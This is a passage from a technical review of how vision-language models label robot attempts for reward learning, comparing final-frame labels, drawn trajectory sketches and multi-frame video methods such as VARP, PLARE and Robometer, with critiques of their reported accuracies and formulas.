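If an arm opens a drawer directly in one attempt and by a detour in another, the last frames can be identical. Both attempts also count as equally successful under Meta-World's official test. *MemCorr-DP* (2026) describes the similar test for opening a door, which requires the handle to come within 8 cm of its target along one axis and sets no condition on contact, the gripper or how long the door stays open. But ground-truth labels for whole attempts usually come from summed rewards, which are higher for the attempt that opened the drawer sooner if both have the same number of steps. A VLM that correctly finds no difference between the last frames then can't match the ground-truth label, even though the task is only to open a drawer.

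A collision may also leave no mark. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) counts a trial as unsafe if the robot hits the table with a force above 20 newtons in any frame. The table looks the same afterwards, and even an image of the moment of contact wouldn't show whether the force was 5 newtons or 25. *LIME* (2026), which trains a camera to move through indoor scenes to a requested view, reports two success rates for this reason. The ordinary rate ignores collisions on the way. The stricter one counts an attempt as a failure if the camera was within 15 cm of anything in the scene at any position up to the first successful frame.

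Harder collisions tend to leave more evidence. Deng and colleagues found that stronger unintended contacts in the pot-lifting task were associated with larger displacements of other objects. But a displaced object is only evidence to a labeller who knows where it started, which a single final image doesn't show. Deng and colleagues gave their VLM judge eight frames from each attempt, including the first and last, and told it to check the frames in between for brief contacts. Even so, it caught only 60 of the 108 attempts that included a contact.

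Smoothness is harder still. *Video2Sim2Real* measures it by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

$$j_t = \frac{q_{t+3} - 3q_{t+2} + 3q_{t+1} - q_t}{\Delta t^3}$$

Here $q_t$ is the position of the robot's joints at step $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The formula needs four consecutive positions, but one image shows at most one, and a better camera or VLM can't supply the other three.

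A final image can settle a comparison about spills because the water stays where it fell, even though spilling depends on how the robot moved the glass. In the Pass Water task, Wang and colleagues could see from the final states that some rival methods had spilled a lot of water and that others hadn't moved the glass at all. However, a final image can't show whether the water nearly went over the rim.

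An image of a balanced pole doesn't fully describe even the present moment. The state in CartPole consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, but a single frame shows only the position and the angle. An upright pole at rest looks the same as one swinging through the vertical at 1 radian per second, which will be about 6 degrees off a tenth of a second later. RL-VLM-F still solved this task. A falling pole soon looks tilted, so later frames get lower rewards, and the policy, which does receive the speeds, can learn to prevent the fall. With outcome labels alone, an attempt in which the pole swung wildly but ended near the vertical could rank above a steady one that ended slightly tilted.

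State labels can also be wrong because a flat image from a fixed viewpoint loses information, which may make it impossible for a VLM to match the ground truth (Müller and Kudenko, 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*). For instance, a camera that faces a drawer head-on can hardly show how far the drawer is open.

In all of these cases the last frame shows too little. It can also point to the wrong attempt, as when an object passes through the goal and rolls out again. Whether that counts as success depends on the rule, and papers that use Meta-World differ on this. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original benchmark and counts a success if the object was close enough to the goal at any step. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts only the last step, to be closer to real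 use. For example, a ball might cross its target and stop 20 cm beyond it in one attempt, and stop 10 cm short of it in another. By the any-step rule, only the first attempt succeeded, but the second looks better in the last frames. By the last-step rule, both failed, and the second ended closer.

*MemCorr-DP* removes this conflict by stopping each attempt at the first success, so the last frame of a successful attempt always shows the object at the goal. But stopping early also hides whether the object would have stayed there. Müller and Kudenko instead let every attempt run to its full length and give one point for each step at the goal, which rewards the robot for staying.

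### When only the end state matters

Many robot tasks are about the result. Yu and colleagues designed every Meta-World task around moving one or more objects into a goal configuration. One measure in *EmbodiExp* (2026), which studies agents in simulated environments, likewise checks only whether the goal holds when an attempt ends. If a user wants an open drawer and doesn't care how the arm opens it, two attempts with the same end state are equally good, and the argument against final-state images fails at its second step. A single image is then enough if it clearly shows the object and nothing is still moving when the attempt ends.

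This is a strong objection, and it probably applies to many of the tasks in which VLM labelling has worked. It is weaker when the test for success leaves out part of what the user asked for. In one pick-and-place task in *Watch, Try, Learn* (2019), the object must touch the correct edge of the table and have risen above a certain height earlier in the attempt. An object that the gripper dragged to the edge looks the same in the final image as one it lifted there.

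Deng and colleagues describe a more damaging case. The instruction was to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the simulator checked only the objects' final positions, and some policies learned to shove the pot towards the can. They counted a success as a shove if the pot had moved at least 10 cm. The rate of such shoves ranged from 0.7% to 7% across five training runs with ordinary success-or-failure rewards, and reached 20% in one run with another method. A label based on the outcome would also count the shove as a success, unless the labeller had been given the pot's starting position.

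The shortcut mattered once the policies ran on a real robot. In simulation, a hard knock could send the pot unrealistically far. A real pot moved much less, so shoves that had counted as successes in simulation often failed. The method that shoved most in simulation moved the can cleanly in 2 of 25 real trials, compared with 6 of 25 for the method that discouraged contact. These numbers are small and several things could explain the gap, but it suggests that even a user who cares only about the end state may have a practical reason to care about the path, because a bad path can produce the right end state in simulation but not on a real robot.

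The path can also help a robot learn to reach the end state. Deng and colleagues gave each attempt the reward

$$R = \text{success} + \lambda q$$

where success is 0 or 1, $q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1 based on the strongest unintended contact, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A success always beats a failure, and quality only decides between attempts with the same outcome. Those are the pairs that an outcome label leaves tied. On four tasks, the robot needed between 22% and 56% fewer attempts to match the best success rate of the method with success-or-failure rewards. The quality score came from the simulator's contact data, so this supports path information in general and says little about labels from a VLM. When the VLM judge supplied the collision verdicts on the pot-lifting task, the gain was smaller than with either of the two contact measures from the simulator.

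The extra score has to be informative to help reliably. Random scores also broke ties. On the can task, they saved some attempts at two of the five values of $\lambda$ that Deng and colleagues tried. At the other three, and at all five on the pot-lifting task, the method with random scores never reached the original method's success level.

### What state labels capture of the path

RL-VLM-F avoids part of the problem because it compares images from random moments throughout the attempts. Suppose its reward model gives 1 point at each step when the drawer is open and 0 when it is closed. In attempts of 100 steps, a direct route that opens the drawer at step 30 earns 70 points, while a detour that opens it at step 60 earns 40. The reward therefore favours the direct route, although no labeller compared the two routes, whereas an outcome label would be a tie.

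State labels can also discourage collisions if the contact is visible while it happens. The reward model can learn that a gripper touching a wine bottle is a bad state, and every step spent in that state lowers the attempt's total reward. For this to work, the randomly sampled images must include enough that show contact. If a contact lasts 5 steps out of 500, it appears in only 1% of the frames from that attempt. Wang and colleagues' Meta-World images couldn't have shown contact because the robot was transparent.

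Judging a single image fails when each moment looks fine and only the sequence is bad. A jerky movement can pass through the same positions as a smooth one. Once an object is back on the table, the image doesn't show whether the gripper lifted it earlier. A reward that depends only on the current image gives the same score whether the movement was jerky or smooth, and whether or not the object was lifted.

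What state labels can do also depends on how the program uses the learned score. Müller and Kudenko don't use it as the reward. Their method turns it into a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, and adds the change in potential to a simple reward for reaching the goal:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after $s$, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses cancel except at the two ends:

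$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The method sets the potential of the last state to zero, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every attempt from the same starting state. Bad labels can therefore slow the robot's learning but can't change which policy is best. For the same reason, good labels can't make a safer or smoother path worth more. Even if a labeller penalised every frame with a collision, a fully trained robot would have no more reason to avoid collisions than before.

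### When the goal phrase leaves out the path

A labeller also needs a criterion for comparing attempts. If the goal phrase is only "to open the drawer", it doesn't specify whether detours matter, even for a VLM that sees the whole motion. The VLM may prefer the direct route from general knowledge, but calling the attempts equal would follow the instruction. If the ground truth counts that answer as a mistake, the cause is the incomplete instruction, not the image.

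This objection is right that more images may not help without a clearer goal, but a path label needs both a criterion and evidence about the path. Adding "without touching anything else" to the goal phrase doesn't help a labeller that sees only last frames in which nothing has moved. The spilling condition in Wang and colleagues' Pass Water task meets both requirements because spills happen to be visible at the end.

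Naming several criteria can create a new ambiguity. Müller and Kudenko describe a choice between one state where the robot has lost the handle but the object is closer to its goal, and another where the robot has a firm grip but has made less progress. Either label is defensible until someone says whether grip or progress matters more. Their ground truth ranks states by the object's distance from its goal and uses the gripper's distance from the object only to break ties.

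Deng and colleagues' prompt for the collision judge shows how detailed a path-dependent criterion can be. It allows the robot to touch only the pot, lists the table, the wall and every other object as off limits, and counts even a light touch as a collision if it moves something. It also tells the judge not to score whether the robot completed the task. Because the prompt is this specific, a missed collision is clearly an error by the judge or a gap between its frames. Nobody could say whether a verdict about the path was wrong if the prompt said only "to open the drawer".

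## Drawing the path on the final image

One way to show a VLM the path is to draw the gripper's route on the last frame, so that the VLM still gets only one image per attempt. Singh and colleagues do this in VARP and call the drawing a *trajectory sketch*. VARP also adds a term to the reward model's training loss. This separate change makes the results harder to interpret.

### From gripper positions to a line

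The simulator reports the gripper's position at every step. When an attempt ends, the program works out where each position would appear in the camera image, using the camera's location, orientation and focal length. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, a point that lies $X$ to the right of the line of sight, $Y$ below it and $Z$ in front of the lens appears at pixel

$$u = c_x + f\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = c_y + f\frac{Y}{Z}$$

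Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 500, a gripper 1 metre away and 10 cm to the right appears 50 pixels right of centre.

The program joins these pixels with a line on the last frame. The line is bright yellow at the start and darkens towards the end, so the VLM can tell which way the gripper moved. Coloured circles can also mark the two ends. Tracking the gripper's pixel position directly would be simpler, but Singh and colleagues warn that this can make the sketch inaccurate.

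Other researchers had already used drawn paths to tell robots what to do. *GT-VLA* (2026) describes several such systems, including RT-Trajectory, which gives the policy a sketch as a steerable instruction. VARP instead uses a sketch to judge a completed attempt.

The rest of the labelling follows RL-VLM-F. It uses the same two prompts and discards abstentions, but each label now applies to a whole attempt. Only the VLM receives the sketch, but the reward model can still learn to score detours lower because a detour passes through states that a direct route avoids.

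Singh and colleagues considered adding intermediate frames, but expected this to need far more queries and a larger memory. Adding frames doesn't have to increase the number of queries, though, since *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) includes three frames per segment in each comparison.

### What rose from 68% to 84%

To test the sketches, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of attempts from Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into, once with sketches and once without. The arm started at a random position that could be outside the camera's view. This made the tasks harder than in the RL-VLM-F experiments, where the gripper started close to the object. The ground-truth labels came from the simulator's built-in reward.

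Sketches raised label accuracy from 68% to 84%, but the paper is inconsistent about what these figures cover. In the description of the experiment, 68% is the average accuracy for "near-identical end states", and sketches raise "this accuracy" to 84%. The summary of findings gives the same figures as a general result. The abstract mentions an improvement of about 15–20% in Meta-World tasks. If the 68% and 84% figures cover only near-identical end states, the paper gives no overall accuracy.

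The paper is also inconsistent about when the sketches help most. According to the main text, it is when the two attempts have similar rewards, but according to the plot's caption, it is when the rewards differ more.

Another problem is that a final image may be enough to distinguish some of the pairs described as having "near-identical end states". Singh and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bins by the difference in reward between the two attempts, and the near-identical pairs come from the lowest bin. But attempts with similar rewards needn't end alike. Two failures that leave the gripper on opposite sides of the handle could have nearly equal total rewards and very different last frames. The bin could also miss pairs that do end alike. If one attempt opens the drawer much sooner than the other, the last frames may be indistinguishable, but the totals differ, so the pair would land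 in a higher bin.

Both percentages leave out abstentions, and Singh and colleagues don't quote an abstention rate for either. If GPT-4o had answered all of 100 pairs without sketches and got 68 right, then answered only 75 with sketches and got 63 right, accuracy would have risen from 68% to 84% while the number of correct labels fell. Sketches could just as easily have reduced abstentions, because they give the VLM more information for telling similar attempts apart. Singh and colleagues also don't say how many pairs the percentages are based on. With 100 answered pairs per condition, the 16-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be under 4.

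Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that the sketch helps a VLM judge safety or smoothness. Meta-World's reward takes neither into account, so a VLM that correctly preferred the gentler of two attempts could lose accuracy for it. Singh and colleagues show one pair for which the sketch led GPT-4o to a better answer about safety and efficiency, but one example can't show how often the sketch helps.

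A drawn path may help a VLM agree with a measure of progress because the built-in rewards give points for approaching the object, and the line shows whether the gripper got there. Another possible reason is that direct attempts tend to finish sooner, which raises their total rewards. Both explanations are guesses, and testing the original idea would require ground-truth labels that depend on the path, such as the number of collisions.

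### Whether VLMs can read a drawn path

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the labelling test. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask VLMs to choose between drawn paths.

In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) generated paths through simulated homes and drew several of them on one image as trails of coloured dots. The VLM had to pick the path that fitted an instruction, such as staying away from a lamp or moving in a zigzag. The researchers wrote each instruction to fit only one of the paths, so the correct answer depended on the path, unlike in VARP's test. Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, chose correctly in 71.4% of 126 problems about a robot crossing a room and 65.5% of 432 problems about a robot arm.

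Accuracy fell when the VLM scored each path in a separate image, probably because its scores weren't consistent from one query to the next. This supports VARP's choice to show both attempts in the same query. When the paths were shown as rows of small screenshots, one row per path, the VLM did little better than random selection.

The most common failures included not recognising which path was the shortest or longest. That is bad news for a method meant to show which attempt was more direct. It is also an odd thing to ask a VLM, because the program already has the gripper's positions $x_t$ and can compute the length exactly:

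$$\text{length} = \sum_{t} \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert$$

A VLM is more useful when the criterion involves both the path and the scene, for example when the gripper should stay clear of anything fragile. On the room-crossing problems, Qwen2.5-VL was better at judging distance from objects (74.4%) than the shape of a path (63.9%). On the arm problems, GPT-4o was the best model at judging shape (69.5%). Some answers named a colour that no path had.

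In one task from *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025), VLMs see images from several cameras and choose which of five candidate motions is feasible. Guessing would be right about 21% of the time. GPT-4o, which labelled VARP's pairs, scored 33.0%, GPT-5 scored 54.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.5% and people scored 87.6%. Judging which motion would work is a different task from comparing two finished attempts, so these numbers don't contradict the 84%. They do suggest that GPT-4o was already weak at judging motion by late 2025 standards, and that a newer VLM might interpret the same sketches better.

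### The agent's own performance in the reward

VARP's second component addresses a problem that better images can't fix. The reward model learns from attempts that the policy has already made. The policy then changes to collect more of that reward, and may reach states for which the reward model has no labels and gives high scores by mistake. Singh and colleagues try to prevent this with a term they call *agent preference*, which they add to the usual loss on the VLM's labels:

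$$L_{\text{VARP}} = L_{\text{VLM}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[-R(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\tau$ is an attempt it produces, $R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of that attempt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. According to the paper, the term grows when the agent's return is small, and this prevents the reward model from giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour.

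The first half of that explanation is right, but the second doesn't follow. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, and the extra term shrinks as $R(\tau)$ grows. The printed formula therefore raises the reward for whatever the current policy does, even if the arm keeps missing the handle.

Part of this effect is harmless. If all attempts have the same length $T$ and the reward model adds a constant $c$ to every step, the gap between any two totals stays the same, so the loss on the labels doesn't change. The extra term falls by $\lambda T c$, so the total loss can keep falling as $c$ grows unless something caps the rewards, but the added constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

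The relative effect is more of a concern. Suppose the only label prefers attempt A to attempt B, and the current policy always produces B. The label pushes the two totals apart, while the extra term pushes B's total up. For any fixed average of the two totals, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the label a probability of

$$P(A \succ B) = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.95, so the reward model still scores A well above B. With $\lambda = 1$ it scores them equally, and with a slightly larger $\lambda$ it scores B higher, which contradicts the only label it has.

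The idea comes from Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, an earlier paper with overlapping authors. Their starting point is that the reward and the policy depend on each other: the policy follows from the reward, and the attempts available for labelling follow from the policy. They want the reward that best explains the labels, given that the attempts come from the policy that is optimal for that same reward. Solving this directly would involve second derivatives of large networks. They replace the requirement with a penalty, then drop a term that can't be negative if rewards are never below zero. What remains is

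$$\max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}[\log P_\nu(\text{labels})] - \lambda V_\nu(\pi^*)$$

where $\nu$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $V_\nu(\pi^*)$ is the return of the optimal policy under that reward. The minus sign means that the reward model pays a price for giving the policy a high return. Written as a maximisation, VARP's loss has a plus sign in the same place.

The two papers' explanations are also swapped. REBEL says its term favours rewards that give the current policy a higher return, which is what VARP's formula does. VARP says its term guards against large rewards for failure, which is closer to what REBEL's formula does.

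Either sign might help in practice. Lowering the reward for current behaviour makes it harder for the policy to exploit a mistake in the reward model. Raising it may keep the policy from changing sharply after every update, although early in training it would also reinforce failure. The code could differ from the printed formula, so good results from VARP wouldn't show which sign was used.

### What the policy results isolate

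Singh and colleagues trained policies on the same three tasks and report that success rose from below 50% to around 80%, though the abstract gives VARP's range as 70–80%. Episode reward increased by about 27%. They compared VARP with a version of RL-VLM-F, which they call VLM Preference, and a version of VLM Score. They also trained policies with perfect labels from the simulator, and VARP came closer to those results than the other two methods did.

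VARP differs from VLM Preference in two ways, since it has both the sketches and the agent-preference term. None of the policy runs that Singh and colleagues describe uses sketches without the term, or VLM labels with the term but without sketches. Their separate test of the term used labels from a script and no sketches. In that test, the term raised returns by 20–30% on two simulated locomotion tasks, a walker and a running cheetah. (The REBEL experiments had used the same two robots, also with scripted labels, and found an improvement over PEBBLE.)

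A 20–30% gain from the term alone is about as large as the 27% gain from both together. The tasks and labels are different, so one gain can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the sketches may have added little to the policy's performance. The term might also matter less, or more, when some labels are wrong. A run with sketches and no extra term would have shown how much the sketches added.

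The 27% figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines episode reward as the sum of the *learned* reward. Each method learns a different reward, so these sums aren't comparable across methods, and the loss as printed for VARP pushes VARP's own sum upwards. The definition is probably a mistake, because the plotted values run into the thousands, which fits Meta-World's built-in reward of up to 10 points a step over 500 steps. The success rates are safer evidence because they don't depend on this definition.

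It is also hard to know how well the rival method should have done. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran RL-VLM-F on six Meta-World tasks in *SPEAR* and reported success rates of 11.3% on opening the drawer and 88.2% on Soccer. The Soccer figure is higher than VARP's success rate with sketches. The two papers may have used different camera views, starting positions and amounts of training, so this doesn't show that sketches hurt. But a general figure of "below 50%" for the alternatives isn't very informative when the same method can score from 11% to 88% depending on the task.

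So the case for sketches rests mainly on the labelling test. It is plausible that better labels also led to better policies, but VARP's policy results don't establish that they did.

### What the line leaves out

A sketch of the path gives the labeller more information, which can raise the ceiling on label accuracy. In the earlier invented example, 40 out of 100 pairs depended only on the path, and the ceiling was 80%. If sketches showed which attempt was better in 20 of those pairs, the ceiling would rise to 90%. In the other 20, the better and worse attempts would look the same even with the path drawn in.

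Depth is one reason this can happen. In the projection formula, doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together doesn't change the pixel, so a gripper 10 cm to the right at a distance of 1 metre appears at the same spot as one 20 cm to the right at 2 metres. On a table, the path of a gripper that passes safely behind a cup can therefore look the same as the path of one that hits it. In an ordinary photograph, the cup would hide a gripper behind it, but the sketch loses this clue because the program draws the line on top of everything in the image.

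This is much less of a problem for a car, because it stays on the ground and a top-down map shows its whole path. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) draw 12 candidate paths, each on its own map, and show them to a VLM with camera images, the car's speed and its route instruction. The VLM picks the best path, and pairing it with each of the others gives 11 preference pairs. Training on these pairs raised a driving model's score on human ratings by 11.94%. A gripper would need at least a second view to show its path as clearly. Singh and colleagues mention multiple views as a possible extension but did not test them.

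When the arm blocks the camera, a sketch can still show where the gripper went, because the positions come from the simulator and not from the image. It can't show what the gripper did to an object there. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) deals with blocked views as Wang and colleagues do, by making the robot transparent. A sketch would complement that well by restoring some of the information about the gripper that transparency removes. The sketched line can also hide details, such as the narrow gap of a slightly open drawer.

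VARP colours its line to show the order of movement, but speed is hard to read from a gradual change of shade. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a car's speed more clearly by marking its planned position with a dot every half second, so wider spacing means faster driving. Its VLM also receives camera views and numerical scores for things like lane keeping, and after fine-tuning it agreed with a human expert on 76% of difficult pairs. Dots might help with a gripper too, although hundreds of steps in a small area would soon make them illegible.

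The line follows only one point on the robot, so it doesn't show whether the elbow hit a shelf, whether the fingers were open, or which objects moved along the way. If the gripper knocked a cup over and later set it upright, the sketch shows that the gripper went to the cup twice, but not why. VARP's program can also record the positions of important objects, so it could draw their paths too, but the image would be more crowded. Drawn paths can't show contact force, because they record only positions.

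## Showing several frames or the whole video

Extra frames can show some of what a drawn path leaves out, such as open fingers or a cup lying on its side. Labelling with them doesn't require the gripper's coordinates or the camera's position, so it works on ordinary recordings.

The chance that a frame catches an event depends on how long the event lasts. If evenly spaced frames are $\Delta$ steps apart and an event lasts $d$ steps, at least one frame shows it with a probability of about

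$$P(\text{shown}) \approx \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right)$$

For an attempt of 500 steps, this gives:

| Frames | Steps between frames | Chance of showing a contact of 5 steps | Chance of showing a cup on its side for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 2% | 40% |
| 8 | 71 | 7% | 100% |
| 30 | 17 | 29% | 100% |
| 101 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

A handful of frames will therefore show lasting changes but miss most brief contacts. They also can't show fine jerkiness, since measuring it takes four consecutive positions. And a labeller can overlook what a frame does show, which may explain some of the contacts that Deng and colleagues' collision judge missed.

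Before VARP, Guan, Zhou and colleagues investigated video-language models as critics in *"Task Success" Is Not Enough* (2024). These critics look for undesirable behaviour in attempts that reached their goal, so they have to judge how the goal was reached. In most later work on labelling, the model instead judges which of two clips does the task better, and the answer often depends on how much progress each clip shows.

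### Three frames per segment

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* introduces PLARE, a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings. For Meta-World, the researchers used 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. For each comparison, the program draws two random segments of equal length and sends Google's Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each, six images in total. The two prompts follow those in RL-VLM-F, with an added request to analyse each time step.

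The last of the three frames is the end of a segment, which may come from anywhere in an attempt. Unlike a single image, the three frames can be judged either by how complete the task is or by how much progress the robot makes. Suppose one segment shows a drawer that stays half open throughout, and another shows a drawer going from closed to a third open. If the ground truth is the sum of the rewards at each step, the first segment is better. A VLM asked which sequence does the task better could reasonably choose the second, because the robot opens the drawer only in that one.

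PLARE also does without a reward model. Its learning rule, contrastive preference learning, scores a segment by how likely the current policy would be to take the recorded actions:

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives the recorded action, $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. These scores replace the reward totals in the Bradley-Terry formula, and another constant rescales the score of the rejected segment. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions in preferred segments than those in rejected ones, without the robot having to practise.

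The researchers collected 10,000 labels for each task and checked them against the ground truth:

| Task | Pairs Gemini called equal | Label accuracy | Correct labels among all pairs, if accuracy leaves out ties | Success with PLARE | Success with RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3.0% | 70.0% | 67.9% | 84.9% | 67.4% |
| Sweep Into | 11.4% | 69.4% | 61.5% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| Plate Slide | 35.5% | 80.7% | 52.0% | 58.7% | 49.0% |
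| Door Open | 10.3% | 70.0% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 65.2% |

The paper doesn't say whether label accuracy includes the pairs that Gemini called equal, but the figures for Plate Slide suggest that it doesn't. Gemini picked one of the two options in only 64.5% of that task's pairs, so accuracy couldn't be 80.7% if every tie counted as wrong. Some ties could have counted as correct, though, if the ground truth was also a tie. If accuracy excludes ties, Plate Slide has the highest accuracy of the four tasks but the smallest share of all its pairs labelled correctly.

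PLARE's average success rate was 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F. Both methods trained on the same labels, since the version of RL-VLM-F in this test also learned its reward from Gemini's verdicts on three-frame sequences. The gap therefore reflects how each method used the labels, and isn't evidence that three frames are better than one. The same applies to the tests on a real Sawyer arm, where PLARE also did better and the two methods again shared their labels.

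Even the advantage of direct policy training may be smaller than it looks, because the PLARE results use the best of several training settings for each task. The comparison with ground-truth labels is more informative about the quality of Gemini's labels. Plain imitation of the recordings succeeded 51.9% of the time on average, and PLARE's learning rule reached 78.3% when given ground-truth labels. With Gemini's labels, PLARE made up roughly two-thirds of that difference, even though about a quarter of the decisive labels were wrong.

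The researchers chose three frames as a compromise, because they expected a single frame to show too little of the robot's behaviour, and 30 would have made each query much slower. With three frames, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each. They based the choice on preliminary experiments but give no results from them. A published comparison of one, three and 30 frames on the same pairs would have been much better evidence of the value of extra frames than the success rates are.

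### Training a model to compare videos

PLARE uses a general-purpose VLM without further training. The alternative is to train a model to label preferences, but it is hard to find enough pairs with known labels.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, made their own pairs in Meta-World. A script performed each task at three levels of quality. Expert attempts completed the task, medium attempts stopped after half of its stages, and random attempts consisted of random movements. For the drawer, a medium attempt grasps the handle but doesn't pull. The researchers then combined videos and instructions in three ways:

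- **Same task, matching instruction.** The better attempt wins, so an expert attempt at opening the drawer beats a medium one.
- **Same task, unrelated instruction.** Two drawer videos count as equal if the instruction is to press a button.
- **Different tasks.** If the instruction is to open the drawer, any drawer video beats any button video.

The last rule applies even when the drawer video shows random movements and the button video shows an expert. Neither robot opens the drawer, so the label reflects which scene fits the instruction. A model could label such pairs correctly by recognising the drawer in a single frame.

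The model uses CLIP, which Liu and colleagues left unchanged, to encode the frames and the instruction. A smaller network combines these encodings and gives each video one score, and the video with the higher score is labelled as preferred. They trained this network on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on five others, including closing a drawer and opening a window. On 100 pairs per task, its labels agreed with the simulator's reward 97.4% of the time. In a second simulator, ManiSkill2, agreement on three unseen tasks was 97.9%.

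These figures are much higher than Gemini's 70–80%, but the tests differ in difficulty. VLP was trained on 45 other tasks with the same simulated arm. Its 99.0% agreement with labels based on the three quality levels also suggests that its test pairs came from the same expert, medium and random attempts, which are easy to tell apart. An expert attempt at closing a drawer ends with the drawer closed, while a random attempt probably leaves it open, so the last frame alone would usually be enough to rank them. PLARE's random segments can differ by much less. VLP therefore shows that a fairly small model can learn to rank clearly different videos on new tasks, but not that the model needed the video to do so.

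### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, applied a similar idea to real robots on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight VLM with about 4 billion parameters, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They deliberately included failed attempts. A failed attempt is hard to label with how much of the task was complete at each moment, but it is easy to rank below a successful one.

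Robometer receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos of attempts at the task. The input ends with a special marker. Because the VLM processes its input in order, its internal representation of the marker can draw on the instruction and both videos. A small network, which Liang and colleagues call the preference head, turns this representation into the probability that the first video is better. Two other small networks estimate how much of the task is done and whether it is complete at each frame of the first video. The progress estimates provide the reward when a robot trains on Robometer.

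They also tried scoring each video separately and comparing the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as VLP does. They compared this version with the joint one using Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well a model's scores rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Separate scoring gave 0.33 and joint comparison gave 0.64. This fits the earlier evidence that labellers do better when both attempts are in the same query.

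The training pairs come from three sources. Some compare attempts of different quality at the same task. Others compare attempts at different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction wins. The rest use *video rewinding*, which turns a successful recording into a failure. The program takes a segment of the recording and makes a copy that runs either backwards or forwards and then partly back. For example, if the original shows a drawer sliding open, the altered copy may show it opening and then closing halfway, and the original wins.

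Training on rewound videos teaches the model to recognise when a robot undoes its own work, so no one has to film those failures. Liang and colleagues removed each source of pairs in turn, and removing the rewound videos lowered performance most. On unfamiliar robots and scenes, $\tau$ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without them, to 0.56 without the pairs from different tasks, and to 0.59 without the suboptimal attempts.

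However, a model can learn little from rewound videos about paths that are bad for reasons other than lost progress. The rewound copy always ends at an earlier point in the recording than the original, so in most tasks its last frame will show less progress. A labeller that saw only the last frame of each video could still pick the better one. Rewound videos also contain no collisions, spills or detours that weren't already in the successful recording.

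Using a fixed number of frames can also hide differences in speed. Liang and colleagues gave both videos eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a clue to quality, but length sometimes matters. If one robot takes 100 steps to open a drawer and another takes 400 steps along the same route, eight evenly spaced frames from each will look the same. The preference head can't favour the faster attempt without some indication of how much time passed between frames.

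### Eight frames against the last frame

Liang and colleagues tested the preference head against their own version of RL-VLM-F, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged each attempt by its final frame alone. The original method compared random frames. The prompt asked what each image showed and which better achieved the goal. The test used six sets of recordings from three universities, with 976 attempts in total. None of the recordings were in Robometer's training data, and three of the six kinds of robot were also new to it. The researchers report drawing 500 pairs from each set for each of two tests.

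| Pairs | GPT-5 mini, last frame | Robometer, eight frames | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts of different quality | 55.5% | 82.5% | 27.0 | 49% |
| Attempts at different tasks | 65.1% | 97.6% | 32.4 | 50% |

The paper gives the gains as 27.0% and 32.4%, which are percentage points. (The rounded accuracies in the second row differ by 32.5.) Robometer did better on every set in both tests.

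The two models differ in training as well as in the number of frames they see. Robometer had trained on about a million recordings to make this kind of judgement, while GPT-5 mini had no special training. The test shows that a specially trained video model judges unfamiliar recordings much better than a general-purpose model that sees only last frames, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra frames. Measuring that would take a run of GPT-5 mini with eight frames, or of Robometer with one.

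Other results in the paper suggest that the frames account for only part of the gain. One is the low score, 65.1%, on pairs of attempts at different tasks. If the instruction is to fold a towel and one attempt was at something else, the last frames should usually show which attempt has the folded towel. Some tasks, such as stirring a pot, may leave no trace. Still, 65.1% is probably well below the highest score possible from the last frames, so GPT-5 mini must have misread many images or declined to choose.

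Another comes from changing Robometer's training while keeping the eight frames. A version that learned only to estimate progress in successful attempts reached a $\tau$ of 0.29. Adding preference pairs raised it to 0.51, and adding failed attempts to 0.64. If ties count as half right, $\tau$ converts to accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

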